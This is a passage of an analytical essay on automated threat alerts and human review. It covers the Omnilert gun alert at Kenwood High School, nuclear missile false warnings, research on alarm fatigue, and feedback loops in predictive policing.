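The reviewer raises precision from about 0.9% to about 15% but lowers sensitivity from 95% to about 86%. Using the high threshold without a reviewer would about double both the false alarms and the missed escalations.

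The reviewer dismisses 9.5 real threats and stops about 9,500 false alarms, or 1,000 for each real threat dismissed. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, the check is therefore worthwhile unless a miss is more than 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

A reviewer can't recover a threat that the software never flagged, so an agency might lower the threshold to send the reviewer more alerts. At the low threshold, the same reviewer would forward 89 threats instead of 85.5, but would also forward about 2,500 false alarms and have to check 50,000 alerts instead of 10,000.

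### Why the reviewer needs different evidence

The 5% error rate has to hold for harmless cases that the software flagged, which are the hardest to judge. A reviewer who would wrongly confirm a threat in 5% of ordinary school photographs might do so in half of the photographs where a phone or an umbrella looked enough like a gun to trigger an alert. About 5,000 false alarms would then get through, and precision would rise only to 1.7%. A reviewer who always agreed with the software would remove no false alarms and would delay the response.

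To do better, the reviewer has to use evidence that the software did not. This could come from a second camera, the seconds before and after the flagged frame, or a phone call to someone in the building. It could also come from the reviewer's own knowledge, since a person looking at the same picture may recognise a snack packet that the software's training never covered. If the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the software's, the two likelihood ratios multiply, so 95 for the software and 18 for the reviewer give 1,710.

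A vendor can test reviewers by mixing staged images of real guns with the software's false alarms and recording what the reviewers do with each. The test should resemble an ordinary shift, because reviewers who almost never see a real gun may stop paying attention.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's schools have two human checks between the software and the police. Omnilert's monitoring staff look at an image first. If they forward it, trained staff in the school system's safety department either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it. Other administrators receive alerts and cancellations only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

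The state's Inspector General for Education investigated the system after the Kenwood incident. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the monitoring stage had filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the schools required a call to the police. This means that of every 2,500 flagged objects, about 100 reached the schools and fewer than one required a call to the police.

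Matthews cautions that not all of the rest were mistakes about what the camera recorded, because some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. They were still false alarms for the purpose of deciding whether to send armed officers. The figures also don't show how many real guns, if any, the reviewers dismissed.

On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's software mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun. Taki Allen, a 16-year-old, was holding the bag while he waited with friends for a ride home after football practice. Omnilert's staff forwarded the alert. According to the school system's timeline, the alert went out for review at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it.

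At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. School hours were over, so the resource officer called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Police handcuffed Allen and his friends at gunpoint.

The principal missed the text cancelling the alert. The Baltimore Banner reports that, according to the inspector general, the principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Someone zooming in like this on a phone could miss the later text. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds.

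The students' complaint adds that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026) reports that the complaint also alleges the software gave 90% confidence that the object was a gun. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reach schools need the police, so if those alerts usually carry such high figures, the figures can't be calibrated probabilities, and a principal who reads "90%" has no way of knowing that.

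### How a cancelled alert reached the police

The safety staff made the right decision, but it stopped only them from calling the police. Fifteen people had received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department, and any of them could still call for help. The cancellation arrived as a second message and did not remove the first from their phones.

Police were supposed to respond only if the software flagged a threat and both Omnilert's staff and the school's safety staff confirmed it. But other people also received the alert for information, and one worried recipient could trigger a police response by calling. If a district cancels 3,000 alerts, each sent to 15 people, and each recipient has a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing a cancellation and calling the police, the district should expect four or five needless police responses. With three recipients per alert, it should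 expect about one.

The principal's look at the image was also a poor substitute for the official check. The principal used a phone to view the same footage that the safety staff had already rejected. During school hours, the resource officer might have been close enough to walk over and see what Allen was holding, which would have been new evidence.

The alert also lost its context before it reached the patrol officers. It began as software's guess about an object, and three people had reviewed that guess and rejected it. By 7:23 it had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which left out both the cancellation and the doubt about the object. A police representative had helped cancel the alert 17 minutes before officers from the same department arrived.

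The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, replacing text messages with Omnilert's app so that everyone sees the same display, and training staff twice a year. The school system agreed to follow the recommendations. Fewer recipients and a better display will probably help more than training, which depends on a frightened person remembering the procedure.

In *Omnilert*, the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law go further, proposing that cancellations enter the police dispatch system automatically, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone, and that officers know when a call began with an AI alert. These measures would have worked at Kenwood even if the principal had still missed the text, as long as the resource officer had said which alert the call was about.

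The lawyers also want designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That makes sense when the caller's only evidence is the image from the cancelled alert. But the rule needs an exception for new evidence, because it would be dangerous to delay a principal who had looked out of the window and seen a gun.

### Did the system work as intended?

The Baltimore Sun (2025) reported that Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said its system had responded as designed. School officials also said the technology had worked as intended. This is a fair claim about the software alone, because a detector with a low threshold will flag harmless objects, and its designers expect people to reject those alerts.

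Omnilert's reviewers are harder to defend, because their job was to stop such images and they forwarded one that the school's staff rejected within two minutes. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting and other problems with the image but declined to share it, citing the company's privacy policy. Allen, who said that police showed him the image, told The Baltimore Banner that it "looked like a bag of chips". The inspector general partly supported the company, describing an unidentified item that extended slightly beyond Allen's fingers and attributing the alert to the position and angle of his hand. The picture may have been ambiguous, but that is a good reason to look at more footage before alerting fifteen people.

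The claim is wrong about the arrangement as a whole, including the staff and the police. The arrangement was meant to send officers where there were guns and leave other students alone, but it sent them to a student whose alert had already been cancelled. The school system in effect conceded part of this by retraining administrators and reminding resource officers what to do after hours.

School officials had a rule for validating or cancelling alerts, and the safety staff followed it. The lawsuit's claim that officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*) is therefore an exaggeration in the other direction. Officials lacked a reliable way to make everyone else act on the result. Training might have helped, but the inspector general could not confirm that the principal and other administrators had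 received the in-person sessions the school system described, because investigators received no attendance records.

"Worked as intended" would mean more if Omnilert and the school system said in advance how many false alarms they expected to reach the police each year and how many guns they expected to go undetected. The false alarm at Kenwood may not have been the only one that autumn. On 7 November 2025, police searched Parkville High School, in the same county, after an Omnilert alert and found no threat, according to the AI Incident Database. Omnilert also faces another lawsuit, over a handgun that its software allegedly failed to detect before a fatal shooting at a Nashville school.

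### Missile warning, where either error could be catastrophic

Governments have worked on the same problem for nuclear attack warnings, where far more is at stake. A false warning could start a nuclear war, while a missed attack could kill a country's leaders and destroy many of its weapons before anyone responded.

On 9 November 1979, screens at US command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a test scenario had entered the live computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command. Fighter jets took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though he was not on board. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, found that none had detected an attack, and ended the alarm within minutes.

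On 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. The command's staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The false warning returned three days later, and engineers traced it to a faulty chip in communications equipment. The chip had replaced zeros with 2s in messages that gave the number of incoming missiles.

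The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported one missile launched from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, could not wait for confirmation from ground radar, which would not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon several minutes later. He reported a false alarm because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and because he did not trust the new system. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had produced a signal like that of rocket exhaust.

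Like a good reviewer, Petrov used knowledge the computer lacked to interpret the same data. But he later said he had thought the odds of a false alarm were about even, and his reasoning would have failed against an enemy that chose to begin with five missiles.

The United States tries to depend less on one person's reasoning. Before treating a warning as confirmed, it looks for evidence from two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, a rule called dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch, and radar later tracks the missile. Sunlight on clouds can cause a false alarm from the satellites but not from the radar. In 1960, a US radar in Greenland gave a false missile warning when it picked up the rising Moon, which would not have triggered an infrared satellite.

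If two kinds of sensor each gave a false warning in one hour out of 10,000, and their errors were unrelated, both would do so in the same hour about once in 11,000 years. But if a shared fault caused both to give false warnings once a decade, they would coincide at least that often. In 1979 and 1980, the sensors were working, and the false warnings arose in the equipment that carried or displayed their data. Phoning the stations worked as a check because the calls bypassed that equipment.

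All these alarms ended safely, but this is only weak evidence that the checks are reliable. Four serious false warnings passed without a war, counting the two in June 1980 separately, which is statistically compatible with a chance of disaster as high as about 50% per warning. The true chance is probably far lower, because several people and checks stood between each warning and a launch, but four cases are too few to establish that.

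### What checking costs when minutes matter

A check delays the response to a real threat as well as to a false alarm. At Kenwood the official review took about two minutes, and the police arrived six minutes after the principal's call. If the gun had been real and the drive had also taken six minutes, officers sent after the review would have arrived at about 7:12, rather than 7:10 without a review. Officers called through the unofficial route would still have arrived at 7:23.

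A two-minute delay can matter a great deal in a shooting. Suppose an immediate response prevents 50% of the harm in a real case, and a response after the check prevents 40%. In the million-case example, the software alone would then prevent as much harm as stopping 47.5 threats completely, compared with 34.2 for the software with a reviewer. Of the 13.3 difference, 8.6 comes from the delay and 4.8 from real threats that the reviewer dismissed. The check still stops about 9,500 false alarms, so it is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 700 times as bad as a false alarm. Without the delay, that threshold would be 2,000 times.

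In this example, a faster reviewer would therefore help more than one who is better at recognising real threats. Faster review costs money, because somebody has to be watching when the alert arrives. Baltimore County set aside $560,000 a year for Omnilert's monitoring service, Matthews reports, or about $5 per student.

Missile warning leaves even less time to check an alarm. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. Waiting for radar confirmation uses up several of those minutes. Either country can wait longer more safely if some of its weapons would survive a first strike, as missile submarines at sea probably would, because it could still retaliate after a missed warning. Similarly, school doors that staff can lock quickly reduce the harm a gunman can do while somebody checks the picture.

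An agency can also begin a response while the check continues, as US commanders did when bomber crews started their engines but stayed on the ground. A school could lock its doors, or police could start driving there and turn back if the reviewer found no gun. This saves the two minutes, but it works only if a cancellation can reach the officers in their cars. Meanwhile, the dispatcher should tell them that the report comes from a camera alert and that nobody has confirmed a weapon.

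## Alarm fatigue

A second check works only if the person doing it still takes the alerts seriously. In alarm fatigue, people who have received many false alarms respond more slowly, less carefully, or not at all. A safety officer who has opened 200 clips of phones and umbrellas may open the next one late, only glance at it, or not open it.

People often use "alarm fatigue" for three other problems that need different solutions. Overload occurs when alerts arrive faster than reviewers can read them. A reviewer who has time for 100 alerts a day and gets 300 will leave 200 unread, even if every one is real. OpenAI's backlog of flagged chats appears to be an example. Complacency is trusting a system too much when it raises no alarms, as when a guard stops watching the cameras because the software has flagged nothing. The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss rare things, and it occurs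 even when there have been no false alarms.

Hiring more reviewers reduces overload, but the new reviewers will also tire of false alarms. The overlooked cancellation at Kenwood High School wasn't a case of alarm fatigue, since the principal took the original alert seriously enough to call for help.

### How people respond to alarms that are usually false

The psychologist Breznitz studied the "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms weaken people's response to later warnings. He threatened volunteers with an electric shock and looked at fear and protective behaviour separately, because someone who has become less afraid might still protect themselves. In one design, three successive warnings filled the three minutes before the shock, and volunteers could protect themselves at any point. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. If people usually decide at the first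 warning, someone who ignores it because of earlier false alarms may not reconsider when stronger warnings follow.

Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, gave 138 students a task and presented alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% answered all of the alarms or none. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed these rates only modestly.

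Matching the response rate to the share of real alarms is a poor strategy when the alarms look identical. If a quarter of the alarms are real, someone who answers a random quarter of them catches only a quarter of the real threats, and three-quarters of their responses are still to false alarms. If misses and unnecessary responses are equally bad, ignoring every alarm gives the right decision 75% of the time, compared with about 63% for matching. If a miss is ten times as bad, the person should answer every alarm, because the 25% chance of a real threat is above the 9.1% at which answering becomes worthwhile. However bad a miss is relative to an unnecessary response, the better of answering every alarm and answering none does at least as well as matching.

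When people can't check whether alarms are true, many answer almost all of them or almost none. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) tested 56 students running a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm marked containers as defective. The students had no way to check the alarms, of which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% were true, depending on the group. By the second round, students in the 10% group answered about 16% of alarms, while those in the 70% and 90% groups answered nearly all. In the three groups where at most half the alarms were true, 16 of 35 students ignored at least nine alarms in ten, another 16 answered some, and three answered almost every one.

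The number of alarms can't explain why students in the 10% group ignored the most alarms. They received fewer alarms than the 90% group (the design implies about 42 per 100 containers, compared with about 73) but more false alarms.

Manzey and colleagues describe ignoring alarms that were mostly false as a rational choice in this experiment, because a wrong decision lost two points whether it was a miss or a false alarm. A tired reviewer may also be acting rationally, weighing misses against false alarms at a different ratio from the agency's because other work is waiting. If an agency sets its software for a ratio of 100:1 but leaves the response to staff who act on 1:1, its decisions will not reflect the 100:1 ratio.

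### Checking prevents fatigue until people get busy

The second experiment gave 80 students a way to check each container, which took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer. Students now ignored almost no alarms. They checked nearly all the alarms in the 10% and 30% groups, although most checks showed that nothing was wrong, and in the 10% group they made the right decision on 98% of alarms. But checking slowed their other work. In the groups where at most half the alarms were true, students completed about 61 chemical orders per round, compared with about 75 in the first experiment.

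Almost doubling the time a check took, to about 14 seconds, made little difference, but adding a third task led students in the 10% group to ignore most alarms even though they could check them. Three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. Overload can therefore cause the same behaviour as fatigue, which makes the two hard to tell apart in a real control room.

These experiments lasted less than a day and used students who knew nobody would be hurt. Even the least reliable alarm was right one time in ten, far more often than the gun alerts that reach Baltimore County's schools are.

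### How false alarms and misses damage trust

In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) distinguished two kinds of trust in an alarm. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is continuing other work while it is silent. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching for faults on a hard-to-read gauge. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 faults but sounded falsely 32 times. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 faults.

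After a true alarm, students with the perfect system took about 0.4 seconds to report the fault. Students whose alarm often missed faults were just as quick, because they knew it was right whenever it sounded. Students with the false-alarm-prone system took 1.7 seconds. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, apparently after checking the gauge, so in this experiment the cry-wolf effect was mainly a delay.

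False alarms damaged reliance too. While the alarm was silent, students who had experienced many false alarms steered worse than those with the perfect system, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Overall, they were worse at distinguishing faults from normal readings than students with no alarm. Misses harmed only reliance. Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons for this difference, including that people notice a false alarm immediately but may never notice a miss, so false alarms do more to convince them that the whole system is faulty.

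Manzey and colleagues found no such effect of false alarms on reliance. The tasks may explain the difference, since Dixon's students could check the gauge by moving their eyes, while Manzey's students either could not check at all or had to open a menu and wait. A guard with a wall of camera screens can also check by looking, so distrust caused by false alarms might lead the guard to spend time checking the screens even when no alarm is sounding.

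Drivers may react in a similar way. In one experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, a warning sound that was 80% reliable helped people spot road hazards about 0.4 seconds sooner when its only errors were in timing. In the other, an equally reliable warning did not help when its errors included false alarms. The experiments also differed in how often hazards appeared, so false alarms may not fully explain the difference.

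### Missing what is rare

People who check images for guns almost never see one, and that rarity alone can make them miss the guns that do appear. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people in laboratory searches somewhat like baggage screening missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that many misses of rare targets come from responding too fast. They asked 20 people to look for tools among toys, fruit, clothing and birds. The ten who couldn't correct their answers missed 10% of tools when half the images contained one and 31% when 2% did. The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed 4% and 10% respectively. The difference between 4% and 10% was not statistically significant, but with only ten people in each group, the experiment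 could easily have failed to detect a modest effect.

Other researchers have found the problem harder to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right increased the detection of rare targets, and these also increased false alarms. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a similar pattern among professional screeners, who examined five sets of X-rayed bags. They were better at finding guns, knives and bombs in the fourth set, where these were common, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where they were rare again.

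Among rare items, people are most likely to miss the rarest. Players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rarest items may also have been less familiar or harder to recognise, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

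A vendor that tests its reviewers on images half of which show guns will therefore probably overstate how many guns they would catch on an ordinary shift. Staged images added to the normal queue may also keep reviewers alert if they get feedback, but the agency then has to allow for extra false alarms.

### Fatigue and the threshold

An alert protects somebody only if a person responds to it. The share of real threats that get a response is the system's sensitivity multiplied by the share of its true alerts that people act on. For example, if a system detects 95% of threats but people act on only 30% of its true alerts, about 29% of threats get a response. If it detects 80% of threats and people act on 80% of its true alerts, 64% get a response.

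Designers who look only at sensitivity will tend to choose a system that raises many false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the large number of false alarms in safety work to this "fail-safe" approach, in which engineers set the alarm threshold very low to miss as few dangerous events as possible.

Fatigue reduces the number of false alarms that people act on, but less efficiently than a higher alert threshold does. In the hypothetical million-case system, the middle threshold produces 95 true alerts and 9,999 false alarms. If tired staff respond to a random 30% of these, they act on about 29 threats and 3,000 false alarms. At the high threshold, staff who respond to every alert act on 70 threats and about 1,000 false alarms. Raising the threshold removes the weakest alerts first, while tired staff who can't tell the alerts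 apart ignore strong and weak ones alike.

Lowering a threshold catches more threats only if sensitivity rises by a larger factor than the response rate falls. Going from the high to the middle threshold raises sensitivity from 70% to 95%. If staff responded to 80% of true alerts before the change, they would have to respond to at least 59% afterwards to catch as many threats. Going from the middle to the low threshold adds so few threats that a much smaller drop in the response rate would cancel the gain.

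Staff who responded to alarms at a rate exactly equal to the system's precision would do far worse. They would act on about five threats at the high threshold, one at the middle and almost none at the low, so making the system more sensitive would leave people less safe. Real staff probably respond more often than that, as Manzey's 10% group did. But an agency can't measure its staff's response rate by testing the software, so it has to record how often and how quickly they act.

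### Hospitals, security teams and burglar alarms

Hospital monitors provide some of the clearest field evidence of alarm fatigue. Barbara Drew and colleagues counted more than 2.5 million monitor alarms in 31 days from 77 intensive care beds in San Francisco. They examined 12,671 alarms about abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false. At a children's hospital, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at work and found that they responded more slowly when more alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action. Some of this delay could be due to overload, since busy periods may both produce more alarms and slow nurses down. Clinicians may come to dismiss suicide screening alerts in the same way.

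Companies' security teams face long queues of alerts about possible attacks on their networks. Bushra Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed and interviewed analysts on these teams in a study published in 2022. The analysts attributed most of their unhelpful alerts to legitimate activity that matched the detection rule. Better detection of the same pattern would not remove those alerts, because the software would need information about what the organisation's staff are allowed to do. The interviews show how analysts see their alerts, but they don't measure how many attacks analysts miss because of the unhelpful ones.

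AI triage is meant to shorten these queues or put them in a better order. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) tested one approach in a simulation, using two standard classifiers trained on public network traffic data and fixed rules in place of an analyst. With the simpler classifier, escalating every alert that scored at least 50% missed 23,693 attacks and raised 12,959 false alarms. Recalibrating the scores and lowering the threshold to 9.1%, which treats a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, reduced missed attacks to 2,286 but increased false alarms to 20,396.

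By that cost ratio, the lower threshold is far better. But the simulated analyst treats the 20,000th false alarm like the first, so the simulation leaves out the fatigue that the method is supposed to relieve. Attacks also outnumber normal traffic in the public dataset, while a real queue may contain hardly any attacks. Chowdhury and Tanvir designed an experiment with 25 students and 15 practitioners but left running it for future work.

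In US cities, typically well over 90% of burglar alarm calls to police are false, often because of users' mistakes or faulty equipment. In December 2000, Salt Lake City adopted a policy of not sending officers to burglar alarms unless a guard or another witness had confirmed something suspicious. Police still went to panic and robbery alarms, which a person sets off deliberately. Alarm calls to the police fell by about 90%, and the department reported faster responses to urgent calls and no rise in burglaries.

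Burglary rates change for many reasons, so comparing one city's rates before and after the policy can't prove that it was harmless. Dallas adopted a similar rule for businesses in 2006 and abandoned it within two years amid complaints about burglaries. Verification also shifts the cost of false alarms from the police to alarm owners, who have to pay a guard or install a camera. Owners then have a financial reason to fix a faulty sensor, unlike when police respond for free.

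### Tornado warnings and the case against the cry-wolf effect

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, so they can be used to test whether alarm fatigue occurs outside the laboratory. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared areas and found that where the recent share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people.

JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that the actual share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they said they took shelter. People overestimated how accurate warnings were, and those who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to act. *Reconsidering The "Conventional Wisdom"* likewise suggests that experiencing false alarms about weather may make people react more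 strongly to danger, though it measured beliefs and the desire for warnings rather than behaviour.

The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Deaths depend on people's housing and how much time they had, as well as on what they did, while surveys rely on people remembering or predicting their own behaviour. A household gets few tornado warnings, and could reasonably see one as a near miss if the storm flattens a house a few miles away. A nurse or a camera reviewer may get dozens of alarms in a shift and learn that nearly all are false, so the laboratory experiments are probably a better guide to their work than the tornado research.

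### What might help

The experiments by Manzey and colleagues support giving people a quick, reliable way to check alarms and enough time to use it. Where no check is possible and a miss is much worse than a false alarm, they recommend clear orders to respond to every alarm, as airline pilots have for collision warnings. Such an order prevents matching, but it should apply only to alarms precise enough to justify a response every time. Otherwise, people will have to act on alerts they have good reason to doubt.

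Graded alerts let people save their full attention for the strongest evidence. In the million-case example, a system could send a red alert for scores above the high threshold and an amber one for scores between the middle and high thresholds. About 6.5% of red alerts would be real, compared with 0.3% of amber ones. Staff could respond to red alerts at once and check amber ones when they had time. Even if they ignored every amber alert, they would still see the 70 threats marked red. With only one kind of alert, they would have to guess which to skip. Manzey and colleagues report that alarms graded by likelihood have improved decisions when people had no other information.

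Making alarms sound more urgent can also help, at least at first. *Combating Cry Wolf* (Fallon, 2004) found that people reacted more appropriately to spoken alarms they perceived as urgent, which reduced the cry-wolf effect. But if every alert sounds urgent, people can't use the tone to decide which to answer first, and they may learn to discount it.

Showing the probability is more honest than showing only a warning, provided the score is calibrated, but it may not increase responses. Manzey's students knew exactly what share of their alarms was true, and many of those with unreliable alarms ignored nearly all of them. A reviewer who sees "9%" may think "probably nothing" and move on, even if the agency has decided that 9% justifies a phone call. The display therefore also needs to state the recommended action and the reason for it.

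Sending each alert to fewer people spares the others false alarms they would not have handled anyway. It does little for the remaining recipients, because the alerts they get are just as unreliable. Each alert also needs a backup recipient, since the only person on the list may be away from the screen.

Removing alarms that require no action helps everyone who receives them. In a pilot on one ward, Boston Medical Center cut audible heart monitor alarms by 89%, mainly by changing the default limits and silencing some low-level warnings. Some of the remaining alarms became more urgent, so nurses had to attend to them in person. A school or police force could also review its dismissed alerts and might find, for example, that one badly lit doorway produces half of them.

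## How alarms and responses change the data and the threshold

When officers act on an alert, they stop people, make arrests and write reports. Developers may use those records to train the next version of the system, and managers may use them to decide whether the alert threshold is right. This is a feedback loop, in which acting on a system's output changes the data or rules that produce its next output.

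### Patrols create records

Kristian Lum and William Isaac demonstrated one such loop in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They used police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California, to study PredPol, software that forecasts where crime will happen. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. Yet estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was fairly even across Oakland. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the records for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although their estimated drug use was similar.

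That result shows that the algorithm copied a pattern in old records. To see whether it would also strengthen the pattern, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for later days. The algorithm then predicted that a growing share of the city's crime would occur in the places it had already picked.

The 20% was an assumption, and The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use forecasts PredPol had given to police. Critics also objected that people don't always take drugs at home, so the survey might misplace drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the loop doesn't depend on the survey, because extra discoveries would distort even a representative set of records. That is right if police record more crime where the software sends them.

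*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the feedback mathematically as an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball is a crime record from district A, and each black ball is one from district B. Every day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

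Suppose the urn starts with 60 records from A and 40 from B, and a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in either district. Over 1,000 days, the officer will spend about 600 days in A and find about 60 crimes, and spend about 400 days in B and find about 40. The urn then holds about 120 records from A and 80 from B, still a 60/40 split. The records don't show that the two districts have equal crime, because A's extra records come from its extra patrols. The forecast also looks accurate, since it predicted that 60% of crime would be in A and 60% of the new records came from there.

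Chance can shift the split, but not reliably towards 50/50. The long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting counts. If the urn starts with 60 and 40 records, A's share ends up between about 50% and 69% in 95% of runs. If it starts with 6 and 4, the range is 30% to 86%.

If the chances of finding a crime differ even slightly, say 10% in A and 11% in B, the model eventually sends every patrol to B. This can take a very long time. If each district starts with 50 records, B would need about 100,000 before it received two-thirds of the patrols. The shift is faster when the gap is wider and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts in which 1% of records expired each day. Estimated drug use justified sending 57% of patrols to the busier district, but within 1,000 days the model was sending practically all of them there.

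Their correction discards a larger share of records from places that get more patrols. If A gets 60% of patrols, the department ignores 60% of the crimes officers discover in A and 40% of those they discover in B. In the 60/40 example, each district would then add 24 records over 1,000 days. The split would move to about 57/43, then closer to 50/50 over time. Giving each record less weight where patrols are common has the same effect without discarding any.

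Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. If reports match the true crime rates, they weaken the loop considerably. When the rates are 10% and 11% and reports count as much as discoveries, the urn formula gives A about 46% of patrols, close to the correct 48%. The loop should therefore be strong for drug possession, which police mostly discover themselves, and weak for burglary.

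But people in some places are less likely to report crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá in which districts with low reporting rates got fewer predicted hotspots, whatever their true crime rate. Residents of those districts would suffer more missed escalations. The urn correction doesn't fix this, because it assumes that reports are accurate.

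### What field studies found

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyses a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions. Each day, officers received a map with 20 target areas, each 500 feet square. An algorithm picked the areas on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst picked them on the others. The officers didn't know which had picked them. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop the software.

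The ethnic mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the areas and days when analysts did. About twice as many arrests took place inside the algorithm's areas as inside the analysts', but more crime happened there too. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower under the algorithm in the third.

The trial could detect a large, immediate change in who was arrested when an algorithm replaced an analyst. It couldn't show whether arrests were biased under both methods, and it didn't count stops and searches that ended without an arrest. It would also have missed a slow feedback loop, because algorithm days and analyst days were mixed at random in the same divisions, so crimes recorded on one kind of day could influence the maps on the other. Because the algorithm used reported thefts, the trial tested for the loop in a case where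 the urn model predicts it will be weak.

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied an unnamed US jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019, the jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to PredPol's inputs, which changed the target areas. PredPol kept calculating the old areas without sending them to police, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without the extra patrols. The patrols prevented about three serious crimes per 1,000 target areas. They also widened the racial gap in arrests, both for serious violence and in traffic incidents, and may have increased how many traffic incidents police recorded.

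The loop can therefore reduce or increase patrols. When patrols deter robbery, there are fewer robbery records, so the software will send fewer patrols next time. Patrols that find traffic offences create more records, which lead to more patrols. A police force can weaken the loop by excluding data on offences that officers mostly discover themselves.

Ordinary crime maps can produce the same loop. In simulations of Baltimore over 300 days, Semsar and colleagues found that PredPol was usually fairer and more accurate than two traditional methods of mapping hotspots. But patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods in every scenario with PredPol, and in 75% and 37.5% of scenarios with the two traditional methods. PredPol mostly drifted towards white neighbourhoods when the simulation used all recorded crimes, but drifted towards Black ones when it used only aggravated assaults.

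### Records cause false alarms

Extra police records can also affect how a different system scores a person. Many of the tools that courts use before trial add up points for earlier arrests, pending charges and missed court dates. Pollanen's "Surveillance Ceiling" theorem describes how heavy policing can make such a tool produce more false alarms.

The theorem compares two groups in which violence is equally common, one of which is heavily policed. A tool checks each person for a set of yes-or-no markers and flags anyone who has enough of them. Violent people have each marker equally often in both groups. Harmless people have the markers more often in the heavily policed group, because they have had more contact with police.

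At any given cut-off, the tool then catches the same share of violent people in both groups but flags more harmless people in the heavily policed one. That lowers its likelihood ratio, and therefore its precision, for that group. If developers add more markers and raise the cut-off in proportion, the ratio between the two false positive rates grows exponentially. Pollanen illustrates the theorem with ten moderately correlated markers:

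| | Lightly policed group | Heavily policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless people who have each marker | 15% | 35% |
| Sensitivity | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 56.7 | 4.2 |
| Precision at a 3% base rate | 64% | 11% |

If each group had 10,000 people, the tool would flag 187 violent people in each. It would also flag about 107 harmless people in the lightly policed group and more than 1,400 in the other. The sixfold gap in precision comes from numbers Pollanen chose, so it is not an estimate for any real court.

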